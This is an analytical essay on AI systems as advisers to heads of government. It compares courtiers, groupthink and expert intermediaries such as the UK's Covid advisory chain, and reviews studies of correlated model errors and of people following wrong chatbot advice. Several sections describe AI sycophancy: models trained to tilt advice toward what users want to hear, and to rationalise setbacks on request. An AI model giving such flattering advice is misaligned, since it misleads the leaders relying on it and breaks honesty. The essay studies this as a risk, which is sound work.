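Human advisers can become too agreeable in two main ways. Courtiers say what their ruler wants to hear because their positions depend on it, though they may privately know better. In groupthink, a cohesive group drifts towards agreement without properly examining the alternatives, and its members come to believe what they are saying.

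### Why subordinates shade their reports

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that subordinates can have a reason to conform even if the boss wants the truth. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that a boss may want an employee to work hard at estimating something when nobody will ever learn the true answer. The boss can then reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own, rougher estimate.

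A simplified version shows what follows. Let x be the number of days an adversary's fuel will last. The adviser estimates it as s = x + e and the leader as b = x + u, where e and u are unrelated errors. The leader rewards reports that are close to b. An adviser who knows nothing about the leader's opinion can do no better than report s, so honesty pays. But suppose the adviser hears a rumour of that opinion, h = b + v, where v is the error in the rumour. The report that comes closest to b on average is then

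report = (1 − w)s + wh, where w = (σₑ² + σᵤ²) / (σₑ² + σᵤ² + σᵥ²)

Each σ² is the variance (average squared size) of an error. If the variances of e, u and v are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 5, w is one half. An adviser who estimates 30 days and hears that the leader expects 60 will then report 45 days.

A leader who did expect 60, and who knows that the adviser's estimates are better, should give the adviser's figure four times the weight of his own. With an honest report he would settle on (4 × 30 + 60) / 5 = 36 days. With the shaded one he settles on 48. If he announces his opinion beforehand, the adviser knows it without error, w rises to 1, and the adviser repeats 60, which the leader may mistake for confirmation.

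In this theory, the boss should hide his opinion until the reports are in. *Why Yes Men* points out that real bosses often do the opposite, perhaps to show dominance, or because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute the theory itself by showing that a well-designed contract can make an employee both work hard and report honestly. A president would probably struggle to write such a contract for a foreign minister, whose rewards include influence and access.

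Under a dictator, an unwelcome report can get its author killed. Stalin's police had shot several of Filipp Golikov's predecessors as head of Soviet military intelligence. In March 1941 Golikov sent Stalin a report that described several possible German plans of attack, including one close to the real plan. But he concluded that talk of war that spring was disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence, which was what Stalin believed. Germany invaded in June. Fear was probably not the only reason for Golikov's conclusion, because Germany was running a deception campaign and some earlier warnings had named dates that passed without an attack.

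### The same incentive in an AI

Training from human feedback raises a problem like Prendergast's, because raters who can't check an answer tend to reward agreement. The user's wording then acts like the rumour in the example.

But training rewards shaped the model before the leader typed anything, so promising not to punish bad news won't change its behaviour. A leader can hide their own view more easily from an AI than from a minister who has been listening to them for years, because they can start a new conversation and word the question neutrally. This works less well if the AI stores earlier conversations or its training data includes the leader's speeches.

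*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than its user and an objective that rewards both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The AI tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who know this can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less, because the advice depends less on the facts.

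Suppose half of a leader's plans are good. An honest advisor approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones, so its approval raises the probability that a plan is good from 50% to 90%. An advisor tilted toward agreement approves 95% of the good plans and 60% of the bad ones, so its approval raises the probability to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. A leader who still believes 90% is over-trusting the advisor. Knowing about the tilt corrects this, but the leader still loses most of the benefit of asking.

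In Egorov and Sonin's model, the distortion does most harm when what users want to be true differs from what they expect to be true. A leader might, for example, hope a blockade will work but suspect it won't. In the model, better-informed users also get less distorted advice. If this holds for heads of government, they would get the most distorted advice on the subjects they know least about.

### Advisers with secrets and agendas

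Human advisers also distort advice for reasons of their own. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, give the example of an ambassador who knows about corruption in a foreign country but suspects that the president's aides want to use the information against a political rival. He withholds it from them, even though he risks being reassigned.

In their model, the adviser prefers policies closer to the status quo than the leader does, and can reveal a piece of evidence or withhold it. A leader responds more strongly to evidence from a competent adviser, so such an adviser can have more to lose by revealing it.

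For example, suppose the evidence points to a change of 2 units. The leader will move 1.8 units if the adviser is very reliable but only 1 unit if the adviser is less so. In each case the adviser would prefer a quarter of the leader's move, and the harm to the adviser is the square of the distance from that ideal. Revealing the evidence rather than withholding it then increases the harm to the reliable adviser by 1.35² − 0.45² = 1.62, and to the less reliable one by 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.5. With a reward of 1 for sharing information, only the less reliable adviser would speak. Leaders may therefore do better with advisers of limited competence.

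Dictators have another reason to avoid able advisors. Denisenko and colleagues describe earlier work by Egorov and Sonin in which a more competent advisor is more tempted to betray the ruler, so rulers may settle for loyal but mediocre ones. An AI advisor seems to avoid both problems, since it can be highly competent without plotting a coup or protecting a ministry. But it doesn't have the ambassador's private knowledge of the corruption, so it can't tell the ruler about it unless somebody has published that information or typed it in.

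### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain why President Kennedy and some of the most capable people in American government had approved the plan. He concluded that members of a close group can want agreement so much that they fail to appraise the alternatives realistically.

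Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, list the conditions under which groupthink theory predicts it will occur. The group is highly cohesive, is cut off from outside experts, doesn't search thoroughly for information and has a leader who steers the discussion. Its members are under great stress, have low self-esteem and see little hope of finding a better solution than the one the leader prefers.

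Janis identified eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of the enemy. They pressure doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards" who protect the leader from unwelcome information.

The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to Kennedy, objected to the invasion in a memorandum but censored himself in the meetings, where he asked only "a few timid questions". At a party, the president's brother Robert told him to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. The president asked more sceptical questions than most, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately. When he asked members for their votes at the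 most important meeting, he did not call on Schlesinger.

Janis distinguished groupthink from fear of punishment. He thought people who feel more accepted by a group are less afraid to speak but more inclined to believe its plan is sound. Robert Kennedy's warning at the party looks more like ordinary pressure on a courtier, so the Bay of Pigs decision may have involved both.

Evidence for the full groupthink theory is weak. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, and none had confirmed the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. In laboratory experiments, how much members liked one another had little effect. Groups told to limit discussion did so, but their decisions usually didn't get worse. According to The Psychologist, Janis wrote in 1989 that a case should show practically all the symptoms as well as the expected conditions,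 which is a demanding standard. Documents and memoirs released since then also suggest that Kennedy weighed his options largely by their political cost, which would make unity within the group less important than Janis believed.

### A leader alone with an AI

A leader and an AI are not a cohesive group in Janis's sense. The AI has no colleagues who could pressure it in private or whose respect it could lose. But a leader questioning an AI late at night is cut off from experts, under stress and in complete control of the discussion. Cohesion is the most obviously missing of the conditions Janis proposed, and it had little effect in the experiments. Control over the discussion did have an effect, and it is strongest here, so the absence of a group is only modestly reassuring.

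Some of the symptoms of groupthink could also appear without a group. Janis quotes a description of Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Johnson, as a master of "instant rationalization". Rostow picked bits of good news out of new reports on Vietnam and invented plausible forecasts to keep the group optimistic. An AI advisor can do the same within seconds if the leader asks why a setback doesn't matter.

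| | Courtier | Member of a cohesive group | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for agreeing | Fear of dismissal or hope of promotion | Loyalty, which turns into belief | Training that rewarded replies people liked |
| Clues to the leader's view | Speeches, rumours and past reactions | Discussion in meetings | The question's wording and earlier conversations |
| Private knowledge | Often a great deal | Often a great deal | Only what users or connected systems supply |
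| Response to being ignored | May resign, leak or delay | Usually goes along | Usually none outside the conversation |
| Others it advises | Few | The rest of the group | Possibly the whole staff |
| Simplest way to get a different answer | Protect the adviser from punishment | Bring in outsiders | Reword the question |

An adviser who resigns in protest gives up a career, which is strong evidence of conviction. An AI gives up nothing by objecting, and the leader can end the conversation. A courtier's motive for flattery is also easier to see than an AI's.

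### Five advisers who make the same mistakes

An AI that advises the whole staff can also make advice less varied. If the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service all draft their memos with the same model, the leader may receive three similar recommendations even though nobody was pressured to agree.

A formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n advisers estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of the n estimates has an error variance of (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The average of k independent estimates has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives

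k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five advisers with a correlation of r = 0.2 are equivalent to 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8, independent ones. With r = 0.8, they are equivalent to 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding more advisers at r = 0.8 barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent advisers, k, can never exceed 1/r, or 1.25. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces this idea to the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work.

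Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Two other 2026 papers measured shared errors in different tasks. *Wavering Oracles* gave seven models a test on which the best scored 95.3%, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* had 15 small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities.

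| Study | Task | Models | Error correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting events | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | Classifying software | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| *Wavering Oracles* | Answering test questions | 7 | 0.285 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough estimates | 15 | 0.60–0.69 | 1.4–1.6 |

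The last row compares each model's average error over repeated answers, using measures that limit the influence of extreme cases; the plain correlation was 0.83. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that average. Averaging 30 answers from the same model therefore removes the random variation but leaves its average error, which other models tend to share.

Spiro's figure exaggerates the problem. He defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this measure, two forecasters who give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. The 0.1 to 0.3 he quotes for human forecasters comes from other research, not from the same questions. Still, all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points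 on average. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so the models' shared errors were not all bad luck.

Models often choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that a government can't avoid shared errors by buying only the best models.

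In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, since models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones presumably also lowered the vote's accuracy. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the correct answer was usually available to someone who could recognise it.

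None of these studies measured shared errors in crisis advice, where there are no known correct answers to check against. The nearest evidence comes from CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, in which all eight older models recommended more escalation for Western powers than for China and Russia. A government that switched between these models might have changed how aggressive its advice was overall while keeping that difference.

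Human staffs can be just as redundant. Suppose five advisers each report the midpoint between their own estimate and the leader's known opinion, and the leader's errors are typically twice as large as theirs. The error shared by all five reports has a variance of 0.5² × 4 = 1, and each adviser's separate contribution has a variance of 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. The correlation between any two reports' errors is therefore 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, so the five advisers are also worth only 1.2 independent ones.

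The danger is that the leader will treat agreement as confirmation. If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 99%. If all five are repeating one source that is right 70% of the time, the probability is still 70%.

### Can an AI say what no subordinate dares?

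In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by returning their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". The shaded report of 45 days does something similar, but a leader knows that its writer wants to keep his job.

The counterargument is that an AI needs no courage to object. Suppose five aides have noticed a fatal flaw in a plan, but each has only a 10% chance of mentioning it. The leader then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of hearing about it. Adding an AI that mentions the flaw half the time raises this to 70%. Even a sycophantic AI could therefore be useful to a leader with a frightened staff, much as Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot helped people while mostly taking their side.

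This assumes that the AI can detect the flaw. Before the Bay of Pigs, a modern AI advisor could have questioned whether 1,400 men could hold a beachhead against Castro's army, or whether the American role would stay secret after news of the plan began to leak. Janis writes that none of Kennedy's advisers challenged the CIA's assumptions about Castro's forces. But the AI could not have corrected faulty intelligence without better information.

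The example also assumes that the aides remain as candid as before. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) shows why they may not. In its model, a leader chooses a policy between 0 and 1, and each adviser has a bias, which is how far their ideal policy is from the leader's. Each adviser's evidence points either up or down. With one well-informed adviser, changing the report from "down" to "up" raises the leader's choice by 0.25. An adviser who wants the policy 0.11 higher than the leader does will report honestly, because a lie would overshoot the adviser's ideal by 0.14, while the truth leaves the policy only 0.11 short.

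With a second, equally good adviser, the leader reacts less to each report, and the same lie raises the choice by only 0.20. The adviser now prefers to lie, because the lie pushes the choice only 0.09 above what the adviser wants, while an honest report would leave it 0.11 below. Adding a source can therefore make an existing one less honest. Migrow and colleagues modelled human advisers, but an official who knows that the leader will also ask an AI could respond the same way.

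In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a different solution, called multiple advocacy. A president should hear officials with different views argue against one another, rather than hope for one candid adviser. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly equal information, staff and skill, the president's office managed the debate fairly, and there was enough time. AI could make departments more equal by giving a small one the analysis and drafting that a large one gets from its staff. But if every department relies on the same model, or on models with the same errors, their arguments will be much less varied than they seem.

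As Janis recommended, a president can also appoint a devil's advocate to attack the favoured plan. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with a single expert's recommendation. But in a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a dissenter who sincerely held the minority view stimulated more and better ideas than someone playing devil's advocate.

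An AI that objects because the leader asked it to is performing an assigned role. President Johnson used to greet Bill Moyers, an aide with doubts about Vietnam, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Janis calls Moyers a "domesticated" dissenter. A leader could dismiss an AI's objections in the same way, especially after telling it to object to every plan.

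## What is lost when no expert stands between the leader and the model?

An aide like Moyers could object to the president in person, but people who build models rarely meet the leaders who use them. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he never met or had discussions with British ministers during the pandemic, although his team's modelling at Imperial College London helped to change their policy. Ministers learned about the modelling from expert intermediaries, the analysts and scientific advisers who run or interpret a model for a leader. A leader who consults an AI advisor in private has no such intermediary.

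### How results reached British ministers

The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, described the chain of experts between the models and the prime minister in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025). University teams built the models, and Imperial's CovidSim was one of many. The teams took their results to SPI-M, a government group of epidemic modellers, where they compared and challenged one another's work. SPI-M passed its findings to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which also included virologists, doctors and behavioural scientists. Sir Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Sir Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, chaired SAGE together and then briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and other ministers. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed.

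At first, civil servants often put questions to the Imperial team directly. Ferguson says that SPI-M's secretariat gradually took over most of these questions so that all departments would use consistent results.

Vallance stresses in *Second Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023) that the prime minister and Cabinet decided policy. He also notes that his medical background was a coincidence, because a chief scientific adviser can come from any field.

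### What the intermediaries added

Ministers received one agreed account instead of several competing models. After each meeting, SAGE's secretariat wrote minutes that gave a central view of the evidence. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, told the inquiry he thought that a prime minister who heard a range of expert opinions would ask which one to listen to, and would end up deciding on the basis of one person's view. Hallett concluded that the consensus method was effective on balance.

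The advisers also had to teach ministers the technical material. Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand and struggled with the idea of doubling times. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

An epidemic's doubling time determines how much harm a delay causes. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. A minister who assumes that infections rise by the same number each day will expect far less harm from the same delay.

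SPI-M wrote plain-language explainers for ministers. From January 2021 its co-chair, Angela McLean, often attended meetings of the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce to answer questions about the models.

### What went missing on the way

The minutes left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in SPI-M, told the inquiry that giving ministers a single view would steer them towards a narrow set of options. SAGE sometimes graded its findings by confidence, but Whitty said it should have done this more thoroughly from the start. He and Vallance described the range of opinion in their briefings to ministers, but this helped only people who heard the briefings or read a good summary of them.

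Some warnings may also have become weaker as they moved up. Graham Medley, another co-chair of SPI-M, said it was clear by the end of February 2020 that Covid-19 would overwhelm the health service. The minutes of a SAGE meeting on 25 February recorded only a need for worst-case planning. openDemocracy's *Government's pandemic modellers 'weren't given key policy information'* reports that when the inquiry's lawyer asked Medley why the scientists had not simply said the health service would be overwhelmed, he answered that the lawyer should ask whoever wrote the minutes.

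Ministers often misunderstood whether a figure was a forecast, a scenario or a "reasonable worst case". A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario shows what would happen under stated assumptions. A reasonable worst case describes the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for a second lockdown. When events did not match the scenarios, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers as if they had made predictions. Some of the criticism may have been fair. According to the Daily Mail, events had already disproved one scenario, with 4,000 deaths a day, by the time the government presented it, which would make it a poor reason for a lockdown even if everyone understood that it was not a forecast.

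Earlier that year, ministers had given too little weight to a worst case. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publishing the findings, Hallett says that all four UK governments knew of a scenario in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. They still failed to act with urgency, and she calls February 2020 "a lost month". A poor grasp of what a scenario is could account for ministers making too much of the later worst case and too little of this one, which over-trust alone does not explain.

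Caveats can also disappear years later. Hallett says the evidence suggests that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. This estimate came from modelling by Ferguson's team. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that two critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. Hallett did write "suggests", but a figure as exact as 48% makes an unobservable outcome look better established than it is.

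The modellers also lacked information from the government. Medley said that nobody told them what it was trying to achieve, so they had to guess when their models needed assumptions about future policy. John Edmunds, another member of SPI-M, said the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was not sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers therefore lacked detailed results on the policy they were about to adopt, although Edmunds was not altering results to please them. Communication improved around the start of 2021, when Cabinet Office officials began to attend SPI-M's meetings.

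The largest gap concerned costs. SAGE's remit did not include economics, and no equivalent body covered it. Officials discussed creating one in June 2020 but decided that the Treasury already had the skills. But the Treasury did not think it could model the overall cost of a lockdown, or of the infections and deaths that would follow without one. In September a briefing paper for the chancellor called the economic effects of a short lockdown "catastrophic" but did not analyse the effects of not having one. In late October Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

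Ministers were supposed to weigh these costs against the scientific advice. Yet in half of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, they used some version of "following the science". Hallett concluded that this obscured their responsibility for their own decisions. It also made scientists look responsible for a trade-off that SAGE had no remit to consider.

The government has since changed some of these arrangements. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), it promises to improve its register of experts and to invite the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency. It also intends to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but leaves future governments free to withhold advice if they think releasing it would do harm.

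### The work of an intermediary

The British advisers did several jobs that are easy to overlook when an AI advisor answers in seconds.

| Job | Who did it in Britain | What happens when a leader asks an AI advisor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Advisers clarified or changed badly worded requests | The AI may query the wording but often answers the question as asked |
| Rejecting bad inputs | McLean found serious flaws in a Treasury model | The AI may accept a wrong figure that the leader supplies |
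| Translating uncertainty | Vallance and Whitty explained it in person | The AI can explain it as often as the leader likes, but its own stated confidence may be unreliable |
| Comparing models | SPI-M set the teams' results side by side | The leader can ask several AIs, which tend to share errors |
| Remembering past failures | Ferguson had advised on epidemics since foot-and-mouth in 2001 | The AI may know the published history but not what people learned in private |
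| Answering for the advice | Named scientists testified to the inquiry | Nobody who gave the advice can testify |

The advisers did not always do these jobs well. An official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic found that the government made too little use of its behavioural scientists, and Hallett found that the same problem recurred in 2020.

Intermediaries also take time. Medley estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by two days at most, and Hallett thought the result was worth the wait. But if infections double every three days, they grow by 59% in two days. The delay would do that much harm only if ministers were ready to act on the advice as soon as it arrived, and in early 2020 they were not. In a missile alert, two days would be far too long.

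An expert who stands between a leader and the evidence can also control what the leader sees. In Northern Ireland, nearly all scientific advice reached ministers through the health department. Its chief medical officer, Sir Michael McBride, was also responsible for parts of the department's policy, and Hallett could not see how he could keep its interests out of his advice. Ministers in other departments did not receive the minutes of Northern Ireland's own advisory group. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy First Minister, told the inquiry she still didn't know how far the briefings reflected the advisers' reading of SAGE's work and how far the views of their counterparts elsewhere in the UK. But Hallett found no evidence that the politicians had asked for the papers, so the gatekeepers were not solely to blame.

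A small circle of experts may all miss the same thing. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists the organisers already knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said that SPI-M's advice was less robust because experts from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group. Scotland's advisory group had no direct expertise in health economics or ethics. But Whitty warned that a group with every possible representative would leave its members less time to challenge one another.

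The experts were also wrong at a critical moment. Containment had failed by 12 March 2020, but they had not advised abandoning it because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that Hallett also found Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment. Much of this error came from missing data, which an AI advisor would also have lacked. Reluctance to go first is a more human failing, though an AI trained on people's judgements could well recommend the same caution.

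### When the leader types the question

Requests to the British scientists were often poor, either too detailed to answer from the evidence or too vague. Advisors had to ask officials what they meant, which delayed the advice but gave someone a chance to notice that the question was wrong. An AI advisor makes it easy to skip this step. A prime minister who asks how to keep schools open will probably get a plan for doing so from an AI, while a human advisor might first ask what closing them would achieve.

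In January 2021 British government departments received a much simplified epidemic simulation, known as the "toy model", meant to teach officials how infections spread and help them ask SPI-M better questions. The Treasury modified it, and McLean and Ben Warner, an adviser to Johnson, worried that officials would use the new version to make decisions. McLean, who had found serious flaws in another Treasury model, wrote that she had no confidence in the department's ability to alter even a simple, sensible one.

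McLean could intervene because she saw what the Treasury was doing. If a leader has an AI advisor build a toy model in a private conversation, no expert will see it unless the leader shows it to one.

Private use also makes decisions harder to reconstruct. The inquiry had minutes and emails to study and people to question, and it sent Vallance more than 650 questions. Nobody could examine an AI advisor in the same way, because its developer might have withdrawn that version by the time an inquiry began, and any explanation the model generated afterwards might not give the real reasons for its advice.

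A saved conversation with an AI could still be better evidence than some of what the inquiry had. Whitty and Vallance gave important advice aloud, and Sir Frank Atherton, the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, did not have the staff to take full notes of his early, informal meetings with ministers. A transcript would show exactly what the leader asked and what the AI replied. But an inquiry can use it only if the leader keeps it and hands it over.

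No named expert is responsible for an AI advisor's answer, either. Some of the British scientists received abuse and threats because they were identifiable, and using an AI spares people that. But an AI can't correct a minister who misrepresents its advice. Vallance and Whitty could both tell the inquiry that "following the science" had been a misleading description of how ministers made decisions. A minister could just as easily claim to be "following the AI" to avoid responsibility for a decision.

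### Whether the experts will still be there

A leader who bypasses experts can still consult them later, as long as they have kept their jobs and skills. Staff cuts that coincide with the arrival of AI would not by themselves prove that AI had replaced anyone, because governments also lose specialists for other reasons. For example, Northern Ireland's public health agency had less capacity in 2020, before officials could consult a chatbot, than it had during swine flu in 2009. A senior official suggested that Northern Ireland had no capacity for epidemic modelling because nobody had needed it before.

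The better test is whether leaders now take questions to an AI that they used to take to specialists. Leaders' public statements don't settle this. Kristersson calls his chatbots a second opinion, which implies that he still gets advice elsewhere first. In the Marine Corps exercises, officers used the language model more often outside their own fields, where they might otherwise have had to find a specialist.

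Expertise takes years to build. Ferguson's research centre opened in 2007 with about 50 people and had grown to more than 150 staff and students by 2020. Five of them worked on its first estimate of the outbreak in Wuhan, and by mid-March about 80 people were working on Covid-19. A government can't hire 80 epidemic modellers in two months unless someone has spent the years between epidemics training them. If AI takes over the routine analysis that junior staff learn from, fewer people will be ready for the next emergency or able to tell when the AI is wrong.

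Experts who keep their jobs may also lose skill by relying on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to help detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall.

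Spotting a growth on a screen is very different from judging whether an epidemic model has left out something important. A doctor sees many patients a week and might regain a lost skill with practice, but a crisis adviser has few chances to practise, so a loss of skill could go unnoticed until the next crisis.

### The case for asking directly

Some leaders had good reason to want to bypass the British advisory chain. Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, was unhappy that her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly, so she set up her own advisory group. Even that did not guarantee contact, as Gregor Smith, Scotland's Chief Medical Officer for most of 2020, attended only 8 of the group's 40 meetings that year. An AI advisor could have explained a SAGE paper at any hour or set out the strongest objections to it. It could also have explained doubling times to Johnson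 repeatedly without embarrassing him. But it could not have revealed what SAGE kept private, and the government published no SAGE papers until 20 March 2020.

Whether bypassing an intermediary helps depends on what that person filters out. Suppose an AI advisor gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. A competent expert passes on 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The leader then sees 85.5 right answers and 4 wrong ones on average, so about 96% of the answers they see are right. A biased gatekeeper instead blocks answers that are inconvenient for their department, removing 30% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The leader then sees 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones, which is 30 fewer answers with no improvement on the original 90% accuracy.

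Leaders cannot easily tell whether an expert intermediary is biased, because biased and unbiased experts both pass on fewer answers than the AI produced. A leader who suspects bias can compare the expert's answers with the AI's, but must then decide which to believe when they disagree, which is the choice Van-Tam feared giving to a prime minister.

Leaders can also use direct access to find the experts they prefer. In September 2020 Johnson held a meeting with scientists who dissented from SAGE's advice, including Heneghan, and with Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. The government did not impose a short lockdown that month, and Hallett believes that one might have made the November lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. Seeking out opposing views is usually sensible, and the meeting may not have decided the matter, since the Treasury also opposed a short lockdown. An AI advisor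 can supply a dissenting case on any policy within seconds, whether or not any serious expert believes it.

Experts can use AI too, so governments don't have to choose between them. Northern Ireland's health department had a part-time chief scientific adviser, Ian Young, with no deputy. Wales at first estimated its needs as about 5% of the UK figures, and Scotland had no model that ran only on Scottish data until May 2020. With an AI to write and test code, small teams like these might have had local models weeks earlier. Young could still have checked the inputs, compared the results with SPI-M's and answered ministers' questions about them.

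## How readily do people, including trained officers, follow wrong AI advice?

Giving experts an AI advisor is safe only if they notice its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether people do by deliberately giving them wrong advice on tasks ranging from puzzles to diagnosis and target identification. Their results seem to conflict. Members of the public accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers, while Israeli soldiers trusted a targeting system less than a human officer.

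### Reasoning puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across the experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers, most of them with the option to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

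In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could use it consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without it got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, including questions on which they didn't consult it.

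The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same tempting mistake on their own. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. If it affected only the 53% of questions on which people consulted the chatbot, it turned about 27 of every 100 answers to those questions from right to wrong (14.3 / 0.53). People would probably have made the other 53 of the 80 mistakes anyway.

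Access to a chatbot that was right half the time raised people's average accuracy from 46% to 51%. If people had used a less accurate chatbot in the same way, it would still have helped as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. But access to the half-right chatbot raised average confidence more than accuracy, from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

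Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer without thinking it through. They add that this is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. The participants did not know that the researchers had rigged the chatbot, and an ordinary one would probably have deserved more trust on such questions.

### Deadlines, money and feedback

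In the second experiment, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. The deadline made people less accurate, but they didn't consult the chatbot more often or follow more of its wrong answers (72%, compared with 75% without a deadline). The deadline also made it harder to recover from bad advice. Under time pressure, people who had consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one only 6% of the time. Another 14% of the time, they rejected its answer but still got the question wrong.

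Among people in a hurry, those who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% of questions right when it was accurate and 12% when it was faulty. Those who used it once or never got 34% right. People chose how often to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a leader with ten minutes to decide may be in a similar position.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they had asked for, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92% versus 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

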